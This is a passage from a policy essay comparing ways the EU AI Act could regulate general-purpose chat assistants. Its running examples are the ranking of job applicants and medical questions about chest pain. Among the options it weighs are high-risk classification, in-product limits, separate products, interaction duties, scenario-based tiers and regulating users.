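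Liability is also linked to the tiers. Courts must presume a defect if a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. An assistant outside the high-risk tier has fewer such requirements to meet, so people the tiers leave out also find it harder to prove their claims.

In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) doubt that any kind of liability can control AI with many functions, because its harms are so varied and hard to monitor.

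### Making the whole assistant high-risk

If every general assistant were high-risk, providers would have to test how the assistants rank job applicants before any employer used them. The effect would extend beyond the uses listed in Annex III, because Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use it as intended. If an assistant's purpose is to help with everything, those risks include bad advice about chest pain. Private users would benefit from this work as much as employers. Providers could also no longer change an assistant's tier by excluding high-risk uses on paper.

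The provider would pay first and then raise its prices, and employers would have a deployer's duties even for an assistant their staff used mostly for letters. The Commission's draft supports this result only for assistants like Company A's, and BSA and AFME oppose it even for those.

Boine and Rolnick doubt that anyone could comply with the high-risk duties, which are written for developers who choose a system's purpose before building it. Article 10, for example, requires training data with the right statistical properties for the people the system will be used on, but the provider of a general system doesn't know who those people are. Its customers can't comply either. A school or an emergency service would need access to the training data and technical details, and would usually have to retrain the model for the task. Boine and Rolnick expect that many customers would ignore the law or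 avoid high-risk uses.

Boine and Rolnick somewhat overstate the difficulty of compliance. A general assistant has countless possible uses, but Annex III is a finite list, and a provider could test its assistant for each listed use. They reply that separate methods and data for each application would defeat the purpose of a general system. That is a good argument about cost, but it doesn't show that compliance is impossible, and they also insist that developers should adapt to the law rather than the reverse.

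Boine and Rolnick's own recommendations are more modest. They want providers to publish their "hand patches", the manual fixes they add when somebody finds a prompt that defeats a safeguard. They also want the authorities to accept reports from victims and whistleblowers, and to publish a database of incidents that includes criminal uses and harms to society. The final Act partly follows these recommendations, since Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority about an infringement. Publishing the patches would show regulators where an assistant is weak, but it would also show attackers, and they don't answer that objection.

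### Limits that work in the product

A provider can instead make its assistant decline listed uses, as Company C does. This directly addresses paper exclusions. It also protects the nanny applicants, because the assistant can refuse to rank them without anyone having to decide whether the father's activity is professional.

The limits burden the provider and the people it refuses by mistake. Dantas supports this option. A reasonable rule wouldn't require a provider to prevent every high-risk use, which BSA rightly says is impossible. The Council's 2022 text is a useful model because it required measures in proportion to the scale and seriousness of the misuse that a provider knew about. A regulator could add a duty to measure how often rankings get past the limits, so that a provider couldn't avoid the rule by failing to check for misuse.

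Limits don't help with the chest-pain question. It isn't a listed use, and an assistant that refused to answer it might withhold the advice to call an ambulance.

### Separate products for high-risk tasks

The provider could sell ranking as its own product or mode, with its own tests and instructions, much as device law lets a manufacturer certify one module of a program. The employee would translate her letter in the ordinary assistant and use the ranking product for the five CVs.

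Buyers of the ranking product would bear most of the cost, which is fairer than charging everybody who translates letters. Having the provider test the product is also cheaper than making each employer do it. If a sound test of ranking costs 200,000 euros, a provider with 10,000 customers could recover that by charging each one 20 euros, but if all 10,000 employers ran the test themselves, they would spend 2 billion euros.

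Dantas and AFME have both made similar proposals. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) supports specialised systems more broadly. It treats a system as general if outside users can ask it to do a large number of tasks. By that definition, a form that accepts only CVs and job criteria is much less general than a chat window. But the paper warns that "use case" is ambiguous. A language model looks general when its uses include everything people do with it, but the same model looks narrow when its use is described as predicting the next word. Regulators would have a similar problem in deciding whether screening, ranking and interview scheduling were one product or three.

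As with device modules, recruiters could still use the ordinary chat window, and a small firm that hires twice a year would have little reason to pay for a separate product. Separate products therefore work only if the general product also has effective limits. A health mode has the same problem, because the employee worried about her chest is unlikely to look for it.

### Duties for types of interaction

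Legislators could keep the system-level duties and add duties for certain types of interaction. When someone describes symptoms that might be urgent, the assistant would have to say when to seek help. When someone asks whether to break a lease, it would have to say which facts it had not checked and where to find a lawyer or free advice. The duties would fall on the provider, so they would apply whether or not the user was at work and whether or not Annex III listed the subject.

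Because such duties need no conformity assessment, they could also start sooner than the high-risk rules. Providers would pay for the software that recognises these conversations. Utah, California and the Commission's transparency guidelines already take this approach for disclosure, crisis referrals and reminders. But the software would miss some conversations, and a referral doesn't make the rest of a medical answer accurate. A notice to the employee would do little for the five candidates in the ranking.

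A fixed list of duties would also age quickly. Coglianese and Crum offer a useful alternative called "management-based regulation", in which the law requires a company to identify its own risks, plan how to control them and keep the plan up to date. Food-safety law works this way when it makes a factory find the points where its food could become contaminated. Coglianese and Crum argue that one detailed rule can't suit a tool with many functions, and that performance standards are hard to enforce when a regulator would have to monitor so many kinds of result.

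For a chat assistant, the provider would have to name hiring and health as foreseeable serious uses, decide how to handle them, test whether its measures worked, and revise those measures as people found new uses. The AI Act already requires something similar for high-risk systems and for the most capable models, but the duties on those models concern large-scale harms, not a bad ranking of job applicants at one firm. No comparable duty applies to an assistant outside the high-risk tier.

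The obvious danger is that a company will write a plan that looks thorough but changes nothing. The company usually knows far more about its product than the regulator does. Coglianese and Crum accept that the approach needs constant vigilance from regulators with enough money and skilled staff. That is expensive, and some member states may not pay for it.

### Grading by scenario

Novelli and colleagues propose a more ambitious change. They would keep the Act's four levels but let the same system fall into any of them, from minimal risk to unacceptable, depending on the circumstances of its use.

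One method for assigning risk tiers comes from research on climate risk. Assessors consider the hazard (such as biased data), the people and rights exposed to it, what makes those people vulnerable, and the safeguards already in place. They also consider how these factors combine, since biased data does more damage where discrimination is already common. They then estimate severity and likelihood, and look up the tier in a table with five levels of each.

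The table gives odd results for severe but unlikely harms. It puts even the most severe harm in the limited-risk tier if its likelihood is below 20%. A wrong answer to the employee's question about chest pain could kill her, but the chance is far below 20% on any of the published figures, so little more than transparency duties would apply to the assistant.

The next step tests whether the tier is proportionate, using a formula adapted from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

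W = (I × B) / (C × V)

I measures how much the tier interferes with the system's benefits, and is 1 for minimal risk, 2 for limited risk, 4 for high risk and 16 for a ban. B is the general importance of those benefits. C is how much it matters in this case to protect the value at risk, and V is that value's general importance. The tier is proportionate if W is between 1 and 4.

For the ranking, the benefit might be efficient hiring and the value at risk equal treatment. If B, C and V are all 4, the high-risk tier gives W = 1 and a ban gives W = 4, so both pass and the formula doesn't choose between them. If an assessor considers efficient hiring less important and lowers B to 2, the high-risk tier gives 0.5 and fails as too lenient, while a ban gives 2 and passes. These weights are invented, but an assessor would have to invent weights too, and a small change in one can decide whether a practice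 is legal.

Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fix such values in advance, but say that assessors could compare them without numbers. They also address the objections that their method is complicated and that member states might apply it differently. They reply that the Commission could set the main factors for each area of Annex III, that software could do part of the work, and that companies would eventually save money because fewer systems would be placed in too strict a tier. Even so, they consider this the least feasible use of their method, and think it more realistic for contesting a high-risk classification or for a company's own risk management.

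The proposal also resembles interaction-level tiers less than it seems to, because a scenario is a system in a setting, such as a program that predicts reoffending in a court where few judges understand its limits. Someone can describe and assess a scenario in advance, but not a single request.

### Regulating the employer or the professional

The last option is to regulate whoever uses the assistant for serious work. An employer would have to review rankings and tell applicants about them, and a doctor would be responsible for advice, whatever software they used. Much of this law, including data-protection and discrimination law, already exists, so this is the only arrangement that covers the period before December 2027.

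*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for regulating the uses of AI and their effects rather than the model itself. People use the same model to screen tenants, write children's stories, draft contracts and produce code. The dangers range from discrimination to invented legal citations and security flaws. These uses share only technical features, such as the amount of computing used to train the model, which are poor guides to harm. Rules for the model itself therefore end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

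They would allow rules based on technical properties only where rules on use are impractical, where the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They suggest this might apply to AI that helps with biological weapons and to image generators that make sexual pictures of real people. The AI Act's ninth prohibition takes a similar approach to those pictures.

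Wang and colleagues also ask regulators to trace the "risk chain", meaning the steps that lead to a harm, and to look for practical obstacles that existing laws depend on without stating them. Their example is biological weapons, but the idea also explains the chest-pain gap well. For a long time, personal medical advice mostly came from trained people, so legislators could protect patients by licensing doctors. A general assistant can give that advice without a doctor, and the licensing rules don't cover the conversation. Something similar has happened in recruitment, where reading 500 CVs once took days, which limited how quickly a careless employer could treat applicants unfairly.

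Employers and professionals would pay for this arrangement. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, notes that supporters of use-based rules want to give developers freedom to experiment, while supporters of model-based rules want to spare users the burden. It argues that use-based rules can be as onerous as model-based ones, and often more so. Companies tend to favor rules that place the costs on others. BSA, whose members sell software, would make the customer responsible, while AFME, whose members buy it, would limit the customer's duties.

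One serious objection is that an employer can't discover or correct a model's bias from five CVs. Another is that when the user is a private individual, there is no employer or professional to regulate. Wang and colleagues reply to the first that upstream providers should not escape responsibility, since they control the core of the system and few competitors can replace them. They don't specify what a provider would owe to a customer who ranks applicants. But they argue that an evaluation means little unless it covers the model together with its use, which is a good reason to test a ranking product as a whole. They have no comparable answer for private users.

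### Combining them

| Arrangement | Private users | Advice outside Annex III | Excluded uses that continue | Before December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole assistant high-risk | Protected by the provider's duties only | Partly covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Limits that work | Protected from listed uses only | Not covered | Mostly covered | Covered if providers act early |
| Separate products | Protected if they choose the right product | Covered only inside a product sold for it | Not covered without limits elsewhere | Covered if providers act early |
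| Duties for types of interaction | Lightly covered | Lightly covered | Partly covered | Could start early under a new law |
| Regulating the user | Not covered | Covered only if a professional gives it | Covered, but without testing | Partly covered by existing law |

Making every assistant high-risk would give the widest coverage in theory, but it would put the most burden on harmless work and depends on a provider being able to test for every use. The other four arrangements can be combined fairly well. In the example session, the employee would translate her letter with no new duties and could get factual summaries of the CVs. When she asked for a ranking, the assistant would send her to a product whose provider had tested it for ranking, and her employer would have to review the result and inform the candidates. When she mentioned chest pain, the assistant would tell her which symptoms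 needed an ambulance, and her employer would see no record of it.

This combination would still leave the general assistant's medical answers largely untested, apart from the referral. A provider could test them against a set of common and dangerous symptoms without turning the assistant into a medical device, and management-based rules could require it to. Device law currently discourages this, because a provider that advertises how well its assistant answers medical questions comes closer to declaring a medical purpose. Legislators would need to let providers test and improve these answers without treating the testing as evidence of that purpose.
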